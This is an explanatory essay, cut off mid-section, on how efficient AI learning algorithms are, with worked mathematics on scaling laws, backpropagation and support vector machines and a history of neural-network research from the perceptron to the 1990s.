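# Backpropagation, neural networks and transformers in the history of AI algorithms, and how much more efficient their successors could be

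## What it means for a learning algorithm to be efficient

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by people. Researchers have changed their main method several times. After 2012, deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic, replaced the statistical methods that had led the field. From 2017, the transformer, a network design that processes each word of a text using information taken directly from other words, replaced recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another. Is the present method near the best possible, or could a successor learn as much from a small fraction of the computation and data? The answer depends on which resources a method should use less of, and on what "best possible" means.

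A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text. Assigning equal probability to seven possible tokens would give a loss of ln 7, about 1.95.

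Training sets a model's parameters, and inference uses the finished model. In training, gradient descent repeatedly changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and backpropagation computes the effect of every parameter on the loss in one backward pass through the network. The unit of computation for both training and inference is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each token, a transformer uses about two FLOP per parameter in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and training adds about four more in the backward pass. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly C = 6ND FLOP.

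### Four kinds of efficiency

When researchers call an algorithm efficient, they most often mean that it needs little training compute, the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. They use this measure partly because outsiders can estimate it from N and D. But the count can leave out compute that the model depended on. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT could not have been trained without it.

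Sample efficiency, a separate measure, is how little training data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It can improve even when the computation per example stays the same. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown divided the progress of image-recognition networks into fewer passes over the training images and fewer FLOP per pass. They found that both mattered, in proportions that varied between networks. Current language models have poor sample efficiency. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls today's algorithms "very data hungry", and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the number of words such a model reads.

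Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it runs, about 2N FLOP per token. A developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer, so a popular model can cost more to run than it did to train.

Energy use and monetary cost depend on much besides the learning algorithm. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that FlashAttention saves time and energy but no FLOP. It reorganises the transformer's calculations so that the chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. Prices also reflect hardware, software and training data. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), the AI safety researcher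 Steven Byrnes roughly guesses that this 600-fold drop combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware and 8 from better training text. He did not measure these factors, but if they are anywhere near right, the learning algorithm accounts for a small part of the saving.

A change that improves one of the four measures can worsen another. DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests and needed a quarter of the compute per token at inference, but it used nearly five times as much training data. An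 algorithm can therefore be near the limit on one measure and far from it on another. For example, a training run may keep its chips almost fully busy and still need vastly more text than a person does.

### The scaling law and its terms

Comparisons between methods are possible because the loss falls in a regular way as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described their final losses with

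L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss and E, A, B, α and β are constants that the fit has to find.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It equals the entropy of the text, since even a perfect reader of English cannot be sure of the next word. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, because a transformer of limited size predicts worse than the ideal however well it is trained. The term B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens for a finite number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. Researchers call everything above E the reducible loss.

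The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were inaccurate, because their fitting program had stopped too early and the paper had rounded its results too coarsely. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They found E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. These constants imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, whereas the old ones implied about 70.

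For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and 0.16 is reducible. Halving the reducible part takes about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or nearly 50 times the training compute. When a training compute budget C is split optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls roughly as C^-0.18.

The formula also quantifies the tradeoff between training and inference. With the same constants, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach Chinchilla's loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. It would need 2.6 times the data and 30% more training compute, but half the inference compute. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a model with many users, and developers take it much further. In their September 2026 essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the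 amount of data that would make the best use of training compute. Developers who do this deliberately accept looking inefficient on two of the four measures.

One should not rely too heavily on the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) grants that it is easy to interpret but finds that it often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. E, the loss the formula predicts with infinite parameters and data, is the least certain part because nobody can observe it. The original constants put Chinchilla's loss 0.23 above this floor and the corrected ones put it 0.16 above, though both were fitted to much the same experiments. For other collections of web text, Gundlach and colleagues list estimates of E that range from 1.68 to 2.01.

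### Compute-equivalent gain

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes progress in algorithms in two ways, as needing less training compute for the same capability or as getting more capability from the same training compute. The compute-equivalent gain measures progress in the first way. It is the training compute an old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the training compute a new method needs to match it. If the old method takes 3 million FLOP to reach some loss and the new one takes 1 million, the gain is 3.

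In practice, two models seldom perform exactly equally well. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), therefore look for a smaller model that has the improvement and outperforms a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. Sometimes no figure exists, because the old method levels off at a loss that the new one gets below, and no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

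Epoch AI multiplies the gain by the compute used and calls the product effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. This is simple when the gain is the same at every scale. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, such an improvement shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. But an improvement can also make the line steeper, and then the gain depends on how much compute is used. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of a method that is 2 times better at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 times better at 10^25.

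A small calculation shows how this comes about. Suppose that the old method's reducible loss is C^-0.10 and the new one's is C^-0.12, with C in whatever unit makes the two equal at C = 1. The old method spends C. The new method needs some smaller amount, C′, that brings it to the same loss:

C′^-0.12 = C^-0.10, and so C′ = C^(0.10/0.12) = C^0.833.

The gain is C divided by C′, or C^0.167.

| Compute with the old method | Compute the new method needs | Gain |
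|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^5 | 10 |
| 10^12 | 10^10 | 100 |
| 10^18 | 10^15 | 1,000 |
| 10^24 | 10^20 | 10,000 |

The two methods are the same in every row of the table, and only the budget grows. An observer who compared each year's newest models with the old method as budgets rose would still record steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same series of models can show exponential gains against one baseline and none against another.

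The two exponents in the example are invented, but the effect may well be real. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute for this reason. In their experiments, the reducible loss fell as C^-0.093 for a transformer and as C^-0.067 for an LSTM (long short-term memory, the recurrent network that led language modelling before the transformer), a wider gap than in the table. Real curves also have different constants in front, which affect where they cross. If the two fitted curves are extended to lower compute, they meet at around 10^13 FLOP, a tiny amount, and below that point the LSTM would do better. A researcher who tested a new method only on the side of such a crossing where it does worse would reject it. However, these exponents come from models of under 30 million parameters, and how far they can be extended has to be judged from measurements made since 2020.

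Changes to the exponent seem to be rare. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites recent studies in which most proposed improvements to models and training shifted the curve without changing its exponent. If that holds generally, many published improvements may together add up to a modest fixed factor, while the gain from a single better exponent keeps growing with the budget.

### What "limit" can mean

A claim that AI methods are close to the limit can refer to the limit of the present design, which is a transformer trained with backpropagation, with every setting tuned and every chip fully used. Part of this limit is arithmetic. Byrnes notes that a chip cannot be in use more than 100% of the time and that developers cannot store a number in less than one bit. The rest is estimated from curves fitted to loss and compute. If tuning does not change the exponents of these curves, halving the reducible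 loss will still take many times more compute, whatever else improves.

A learning algorithm's efficiency can also be judged against the human brain. The brain can learn language from the experience of one childhood, so a method that needs far more words than a child hears is using more than the minimum. The comparison is complicated because evolution may have supplied part of what the child appears to learn. Nothing shows that evolution found the best possible procedure, and a machine could in principle do better.

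Efficiency can also be measured against mathematical limits, such as the entropy E. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer symbols on average than the entropy of its source requires. Any predictor of text can be turned into a code for it, so no predictor can keep its average loss below E. But E doesn't determine how few examples or FLOP a learner needs to get near that loss, and those are the quantities in dispute. A method could reach the limit of its own design, still need orders of magnitude more data than a brain, and be even further from any proven limit.

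Byrnes describes two schools of thought about how much more efficient learning algorithms could become. The one he generally sides with holds that, paradigm changes aside, people working on a machine-learning problem very quickly get close to the most efficient solution their data and hardware allow. The other holds that very many improvements remain undiscovered, which would take many thousands of person-years to find and would together make learning orders of magnitude more efficient.

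## From hand-written rules to backpropagation, 1956 to 1989

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Over the next three decades, most AI researchers wrote their programs' knowledge by hand. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, notes that a history of AI written in the 1980s would have emphasised theorem proving, logic programming, expert systems and heuristic search. A smaller group worked on neural networks, which learn their parameters from examples, but for most of this period its best-known members could train only one layer of a network.

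### Expert systems

An expert system applies if-then rules that its builders have collected from specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on the diagnosis and treatment of infectious diseases. *MYCIN*, a short description of the program, prints its rule 050, which has three conditions: the patient has a primary infection of the bloodstream, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gastrointestinal tract. If all three hold, MYCIN assigns a strength of 0.7 to the conclusion that the organism is bacteroides.

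The program works backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules whose conclusions concern identity, including rule 050, and checks their conditions one by one. Some of those conditions are the conclusions of other rules, so it checks those rules in the same way. When no rule can settle a condition, such as where the culture came from, the program prompts the doctor for the answer. It can also list the rules it used, so a doctor can check the reasoning.

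None of this takes much computation, but getting the rules takes a lot of work. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, call this step a "well-known and crucial bottleneck", because someone has to draw the knowledge out of a specialist and put it into a form the program can use. PUFF, an expert system for diagnosing lung disorders, had 55 rules. No medical textbook contained them, so engineers worked intensively with one lung physiologist to extract them.

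MYCIN's builders had already run into the bottleneck with DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program. They recall in *Knowledge Engineering* that DENDRAL's first version had a function called WEIGHT that returned 12 for carbon, and that a programmer had to change the function for each new element or isotope. Keeping knowledge in separate rules made such changes easier, but a person still had to supply every rule.

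An expert system uses specialists' time instead of training data and training compute, so its efficiency can't be judged by data and compute alone. Each new rule takes more of that time. The specialists must also be able to state what they know. Almost anyone can recognise a handwritten 7, but nobody can write down rules that cover all the ways people write it.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

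Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had started from examples instead. His perceptron, which he published in 1958, multiplies each input by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0, and otherwise y = 0.

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more parameter, which sets the threshold. For each training example, a person supplies the correct answer t, and the machine changes its parameters by

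wᵢ ← wᵢ + (t − y)xᵢ and b ← b + (t − y).

If the output is right, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If the output is 0 and should have been 1, the weights of all the active inputs go up. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs starts with every parameter at 0, and the input (1, 0) should give 1. The sum is 0, so the output is 0 instead of 1, and w₁ and b both become 1. The input (0, 0) should give 0 but now gives 1, so the correction takes b back to 0. After these two corrections, the perceptron gets both examples right.

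Rosenblatt proved that this always works when it can work at all. If some setting of the parameters classifies every training example correctly, the rule reaches such a setting after a bounded number of errors. But for some tasks no such setting exists. The simplest is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron that computed it would have to meet four requirements:

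| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the top and bottom ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no amount of training can produce weights that meet all four requirements.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more than this. Rosenblatt's machines usually had a layer of units between the input and the output, but he wired that layer at random and trained only the connections after it. Minsky and Papert showed that if each unit in that layer receives only part of an image, the machine cannot compute parity (whether the number of black pixels is odd), of which XOR is the two-pixel case. They also showed that the units need more and more connections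 as the image grows for the machine to detect whether a figure is in one piece.

They did not show that networks with several layers of adjustable weights have these limits. A network can compute XOR with only two hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs. Let h₁ be 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, let h₂ be 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and let the output be 1 when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5. This network gives the right answer in all four cases, but a person had to choose its weights.

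Many readers nonetheless took the book as being about neural networks in general. *Historical Context and Timeline*, a university course text, lists that misreading as one cause of the decline in neural network research. Schmidhuber rejects the usual story that the field stopped there until the 1980s. In 1965, in Soviet Ukraine, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had published a way to train deep networks. They added layers one at a time, fitted each by regression and pruned units that did not help on separate data. By 1971 the method had produced an eight-layer network. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train all the layers together by gradient descent, and his student Saito trained a five-layer network with two trainable layers.

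These results show that the book's theorems had never ruled out deep networks, but American researchers may not have known this. Amari's 1967 paper was in English, but the book that reported Saito's experiments was in Japanese. According to the same course text, Amari's proposal remained largely unknown in the West until much later.

### Blame for hidden units

The perceptron's rule needs the correct output t for every unit it trains, but the training data supply t only for the output units. When a network with hidden units makes a mistake, the data do not show which hidden units contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

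Rosenblatt tried to solve this problem in 1962 with a procedure he called "back-propagating error-correction". According to the online essay *backstory of backpropagation*, he used rough rules to invent errors for the hidden units from the errors at the output. Training became unstable unless the first layer changed much more slowly than the second. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff of Stanford had trained a single unit by gradient descent, but for networks they also used rough rules. If the network's output was wrong, their machine corrected the hidden units whose own outputs were closest to changing. Widrow later said that "we would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop".

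The threshold prevented researchers from training these units by gradient descent. When a unit can output only 0 or 1, a slight change to one of its weights nearly always leaves the output unchanged, and occasionally flips it. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve solves this, because every small change in a weight then has a small effect on the output. Early researchers resisted this partly for biological reasons. Paul Werbos, who suggested smooth units to Minsky in the early 1970s, recalled him answering that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator".

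### Backpropagation from the chain rule

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input x, one hidden unit and one output y. With adjustable weights w and v and a target t, the forward pass computes

a = wx, h = tanh(a), y = vh, L = ½(y − t)².

L is the loss. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and its slope at a is 1 − h².

Training needs to know how L changes when w or v changes slightly. By the chain rule of calculus, if L depends on y and y depends on h, then ∂L/∂h is ∂L/∂y times ∂y/∂h. Backpropagation applies this rule from the loss backwards, and each line uses a result from an earlier line:

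∂L/∂y = y − t

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂y × h

∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂y × v

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂h × (1 − h²)

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a × x

The table shows one full update for x = 2, t = 1, w = 0.25 and v = 0.5. The step size is 0.1, so the update subtracts a tenth of each weight's derivative from that weight. The results come from unrounded numbers.

| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | a = 0.25 × 2 | 0.500 |
| | h = tanh(0.5) | 0.462 |
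| | y = 0.5 × 0.462 | 0.231 |
| | L = ½(0.231 − 1)² | 0.296 |
| Backward | ∂L/∂y = 0.231 − 1 | −0.769 |
| | ∂L/∂v = −0.769 × 0.462 | −0.355 |
| | ∂L/∂h = −0.769 × 0.5 | −0.384 |
| | ∂L/∂a = −0.384 × (1 − 0.462²) | −0.302 |
| | ∂L/∂w = −0.302 × 2 | −0.605 |
| Update | v = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.355 | 0.536 |
| | w = 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.605 | 0.310 |

Both derivatives are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Another forward pass with the new weights gives a loss of 0.248, down from 0.296.

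To check the derivative for w by brute force, one can raise w from 0.25 to 0.251 and run the original network again. The loss falls by 0.000604, or 0.604 per unit of w, which agrees with the table apart from a small error due to the size of the change. This run gives only the derivative for w, so v would need a separate run.

In a larger network, a hidden unit j feeds several units k in the next layer, and its effects on the loss through all of them add up:

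∂L/∂hⱼ = Σₖ vₖⱼ × ∂L/∂aₖ

where vₖⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit k. This is the rule for assigning blame that Rosenblatt and Widrow lacked. A hidden unit needs no target of its own, because its share of the blame is the sum of the blame on the units it feeds, weighted by the connections to them. The derivative for any single weight is then the blame on the unit it leads to, multiplied by the output of the unit it comes from.

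Backpropagation is an efficient way to apply the chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the common claim that backpropagation is merely the chain rule. A very inefficient way to apply the rule is to trace every path by which an input influences the loss, multiply the slopes along each path and add up the products. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, 10²⁰ paths lead from one input to one output. Backpropagation gets the same answer with one multiplication for each of the roughly 90,000 connections, plus one for the slope of each unit, because it calculates each unit's effect on the loss once and reuses the result for every path through that unit.

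### Who found it

Control engineers were the first to come close to backpropagation. In 1960 Henry Kelley passed derivatives backwards through the stages of a controlled process, and Arthur Bryson and Stuart Dreyfus did related work soon afterwards. Their methods passed derivatives from each stage to the one before it and did not handle links that skip stages.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at the University of Helsinki, published the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, reports that the idea came to Linnainmaa in a Copenhagen park. Linnainmaa wanted to know how the rounding errors in a long calculation affect its final result. This is mathematically the same problem, with a tiny rounding error in place of a tiny change to a weight. The thesis was in Finnish, and he published part of it in English only in 1976.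 He did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and few people noticed it until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank adds that a chemical engineer, Gerardi Ostrowski, had used the method some five years before Linnainmaa.

Werbos worked out backpropagation independently at Harvard around 1971, while trying to turn Freud's notion of psychic energy into equations. By his account, his thesis committee first doubted that it would work and later called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He earned the degree in 1974 by using the method to fit a statistical model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation. Schmidhuber's post *Who invented backpropagation?* describes the thesis's discussion of neural networks as preliminary. In 1982, Werbos proposed in print to train neural networks with backpropagation.

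That same year David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered the method. He had read *Perceptrons* and believed that a general solution to XOR would revive neural networks. His collaborator Geoffrey Hinton objected that it could not work, because hidden units that start with the same weights would all change in the same way and remain identical. Random starting weights solve that problem. Hinton also expected gradient descent to get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse even though much better weights exist further away. He preferred Boltzmann machines, networks of units that switch on and off at random, which he had developed with Terrence Sejnowski. Sejnowski tried backpropagation and found it about ten times faster.

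Hinton came back to backpropagation only after more than a year of failing to make Boltzmann machines work well. He wrote a program in a weekend and used it to train a network to copy eight inputs to eight outputs through three hidden units. He knew that three on-off units can represent eight cases as binary numbers, and he looked for those codes in the weights. When he didn't find them, he concluded that the method had failed. Then he saw that the error was zero, because the network had learned a different code.

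*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation famous. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams stressed that, after training, the hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain", and that this ability to create features distinguishes the method from the perceptron's. Sejnowski soon used backpropagation to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights. Critics told him that a network with so many weights would only memorise the training examples, but with enough data it also did well on new ones.

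In 1989 Yann LeCun and six colleagues published *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. They used a convolutional network, in which one small set of weights is applied across the whole image. A detector for patches of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights and fits into a 16-by-16 image in 144 positions. Separate detectors for all those positions would need 3,600 weights. Backpropagation works easily with shared weights, because the derivative for each one is the sum of its derivatives at every position. Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced the basic design in 1979, and Alex Waibel had combined it with backpropagation for speech in 1987. People chose the layout of these networks but didn't have to write rules for recognizing each digit or sound.

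The dispute over credit is mostly about the 1986 paper, whose four references include neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. Schmidhuber complains that several authors who republished backpropagation in the 1980s failed to cite the earlier work even in later surveys. He led a group that competed with Hinton's and acknowledges that his history may appear to involve a conflict of interest, but his dates for Linnainmaa and Werbos agree with the other accounts. Rumelhart said that he and his colleagues had not known of the earlier work. Hinton has called press claims that he invented backpropagation "completely wrong", according to the news site Synced (2020). *backstory of backpropagation* distinguishes being first from having influence. It credits Linnainmaa only with being first and Rumelhart only with influence, and it gives Werbos the best claim to both. That seems fair, since the two sides hardly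 disagree on the facts.

The delay before backpropagation matters more than the credit for it in judging how much algorithms can still improve. The 1986 paper came 28 years after the perceptron, although the necessary mathematics was old and control engineers were using something similar. Slow computers explain part of the delay. Schmidhuber estimates that computation became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and Minsky said in 1991 that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for the method. But Hinton had both the algorithm and a computer that could run it, and still put it off. Steven Byrnes says that researchers soon get close to the most efficient method, with an exception for paradigm changes, and backpropagation shows how large that exception can be.

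### What a gradient costs

The gradient is the list of a function's derivatives, one for each parameter. In 1982 the mathematician Philip Wolfe observed that computing a function and its gradient together usually takes about 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone, provided the calculation shares quantities sensibly. He called it a misconception that a gradient with n entries must take about n times as much work as one evaluation of the function, which many people had assumed. In 1983 Walter Baur and Volker Strassen published a general result for functions built from arithmetic operations, which Griewank calls the cheap gradient principle. It states that computing the gradient takes at most a small constant times as much work as evaluating the function once, however many parameters the function has.

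This is because each operation in the forward pass gives rise to one matching operation in the backward pass, which takes only a few times as much computation. Griewank puts the constant at exactly 3 for functions made of additions and multiplications, counting only the multiplications.

In a neural network, the 3 is easy to find. For each token, nearly every weight takes part in three multiplications, each followed by an addition:

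1. In the forward pass, the network multiplies the weight by the value coming in and adds the product to the receiving unit's sum.
2. In the backward pass, it multiplies the same weight by the blame on the receiving unit and adds the product to the blame on the sending unit.
3. To get the weight's own derivative, it multiplies the blame on the receiving unit by the value that came in, and adds the product to a running total over all the tokens in the batch.

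Each line takes 2 FLOP, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives the rule C = 6ND. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as applying tanh or a similar function at each unit and updating the parameters once per batch. It also leaves out the part of a transformer's attention that compares tokens with one another, because that part uses no parameters. These comparisons take a lot of computation when texts are long.

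In a network with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, a forward pass takes about 248 million FLOP per token. The backward pass brings the total to 744 million FLOP and gives all 124 million derivatives. Testing the parameters one at a time, as in the check on w above, would take a separate forward pass for each, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per token, which is 41 million times as much as backpropagation needs. On a chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, training on 20 tokens per parameter would take about five hours with backpropagation and 24,000 years if each parameter were tested separately.

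Backpropagation cuts the compute needed to find the derivatives by a factor equal to about a third of the number of parameters, so the saving grows with the network. It saves nothing for the two-weight network in the worked example, because testing both weights takes three forward passes and backpropagation takes about as much compute. Backpropagation is an extreme case of a scale-dependent gain, one whose size depends on the amount of compute. Minsky had once built a learning machine that estimated one derivative per cycle by changing a variable and watching the result. It learned so badly that, according to Werbos, Minsky lost faith in this whole line of research. Werbos pointed out in 1982 that computing all the derivatives in one cycle increases efficiency in proportion to the number of parameters.

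The principle holds only because the loss is a single number. The computation needed to find the derivatives of m separate outputs generally grows with m, and Griewank gives a simple function for which no method could avoid this.

Backpropagation also needs a lot of memory. The backward pass uses values from the forward pass in reverse order, as it used h in the worked example. The simplest program stores them all, so its memory use grows with the number of operations. Checkpointing stores only some of the values and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. Griewank estimated that a good compromise between storing and recomputing can keep the increase in both memory and time to a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

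### Computing gradients and learning from them

Backpropagation is close to the best possible method for computing gradients. It computes the exact gradient with about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. If a training step must include at least one forward pass, no replacement could cut the arithmetic per step by more than a factor of about 3.

That limit applies to calculating the gradient, but learning also depends on how the learner uses it. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes backpropagation as a special case of a general technique for computing derivatives, while the learning itself is gradient descent. Minsky and Papert made the same distinction as a criticism. In a 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, they wrote that backpropagation is "merely a particular way to compute a gradient", and that many enthusiasts mistook it for a new kind of learning that escapes the limits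 of hill-climbing, which is improvement by small local steps. They also expected it to fail on large problems, and in 1991 Minsky said that it "cannot learn anything difficult". He was badly wrong about that, but the distinction between computing a gradient and learning from it is still correct.

A loss with two parameters, L = ½(p² + 100q²), shows how much can depend on how an algorithm uses the gradient. Its lowest point is at p = q = 0, and its exact gradient, (p, 100q), takes almost no computation. Because the loss is so steep in q, gradient descent is unstable unless its step size is below 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, q reaches zero in one step, but p shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Newton's method uses the same gradient but divides each derivative by the curvature in that direction, which is 1 for p and 100 for q,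 and reaches the lowest point in a single step. For a network with 124 million parameters, however, it would need about 10¹⁶ curvatures, including those between pairs of parameters, which is too many to store. This obstacle is separate from the work of computing the gradient.

The cheap gradient principle accounts for the 6 in C = 6ND. It does not limit how far the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D, could fall if a learner got more out of each parameter and each example.

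## How neural networks displaced other machine-learning methods, 1989 to 2014

The network that read handwritten zip codes in 1989 led to a commercial success. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a system that was using convolutional networks to read several million bank cheques a day. Yet for most of the two decades after 1989, researchers in vision, speech and translation preferred other methods, which often worked better on the data and computers they had.

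### Why deep networks disappointed

Backpropagation trained networks with one or two hidden layers well, but networks with many layers usually learned badly, partly because the error signal, or gradient, is multiplied by the slope of each unit it passes on its way back through the network. Many networks used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 whose slope is never more than 1/4. Along a chain of ten such units with weights of 1, the signal shrinks by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the first layers hardly change. With large weights, it can instead grow extremely large. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, note that gradients differ greatly in size between layers unless the scale of the starting weights is chosen carefully. No single step size then suits all the layers, even though the gradients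 are exact.

Many researchers concluded that nobody could train a deep network from random starting weights. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto called this a mistake in 2017, when they republished their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. In their view, deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had in the 1980s. This account comes from researchers whose method won, and the rival methods also had real strengths.

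### Support vector machines

A perceptron stops at the first boundary that classifies its training examples correctly. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. These nearest examples are the support vectors, and deleting all the others would not move the boundary.

A straight boundary still cannot compute XOR, but it can if the machine also receives the product of the two inputs, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 in exactly the right cases. For images, adding such products soon becomes hopeless. An image of 256 pixels has about 10¹⁶ products of up to seven pixels. The kernel trick avoids computing them. Training and classification need only the dot product of two examples' features, meaning the sum of the products of matching entries, and a simple function of the original inputs can give the same number. For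 two inputs and products of up to two of them,

(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + 1)² = u₁²v₁² + u₂²v₂² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + 2u₁v₁ + 2u₂v₂ + 1.

The right side is the dot product of the six features (u₁², u₂², √2u₁u₂, √2u₁, √2u₂, 1) with the same six features of v. The left side, called the kernel K(u, v), takes three multiplications to compute. The kernel for the 10¹⁶ features of an image takes 256 multiplications and a seventh power.

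The finished machine classifies a new example x by the sign of

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢtᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

where tᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of training example xᵢ, and αᵢ is zero for every example except the support vectors. To find the α's, training maximises

Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ ΣᵢΣⱼ αᵢαⱼtᵢtⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

with no αᵢ below zero and Σᵢ αᵢtᵢ = 0. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to classes that overlap, by letting some examples fall on the wrong side at a penalty.

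This optimisation problem is convex, so every local optimum is as good as the best one. Training the machine on the same data always gives the same boundary, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. If the boundary separates the training examples without error, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so a machine with 10¹⁶ features can still generalise from a few thousand examples.

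Cortes and Vapnik worked at AT&T Bell Labs, as LeCun did, and tested their machine against one of his convolutional networks, LeNet1. They used 7,300 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service for training and 2,000 for testing.

| Classifier | Error on postal digits |
|---|---|
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 16% |
| Best network with two layers | 6.6% |
| LeNet1 | 5.1% |
| Support vector machine, products of 2 to 7 pixels | 4.2–4.7% |
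| People | 2.5% |

The support vector machine also trained faster than LeNet1. Cortes and Vapnik had helped it by centring, straightening and smoothing the digits first. But in a second test, with 60,000 training images, its error was only 1.1% even without this step. The organisers of that test found this remarkable because the machine had no built-in information about the geometry of images, and would have done as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Scrambling the pixels would ruin the performance of a convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels being related.

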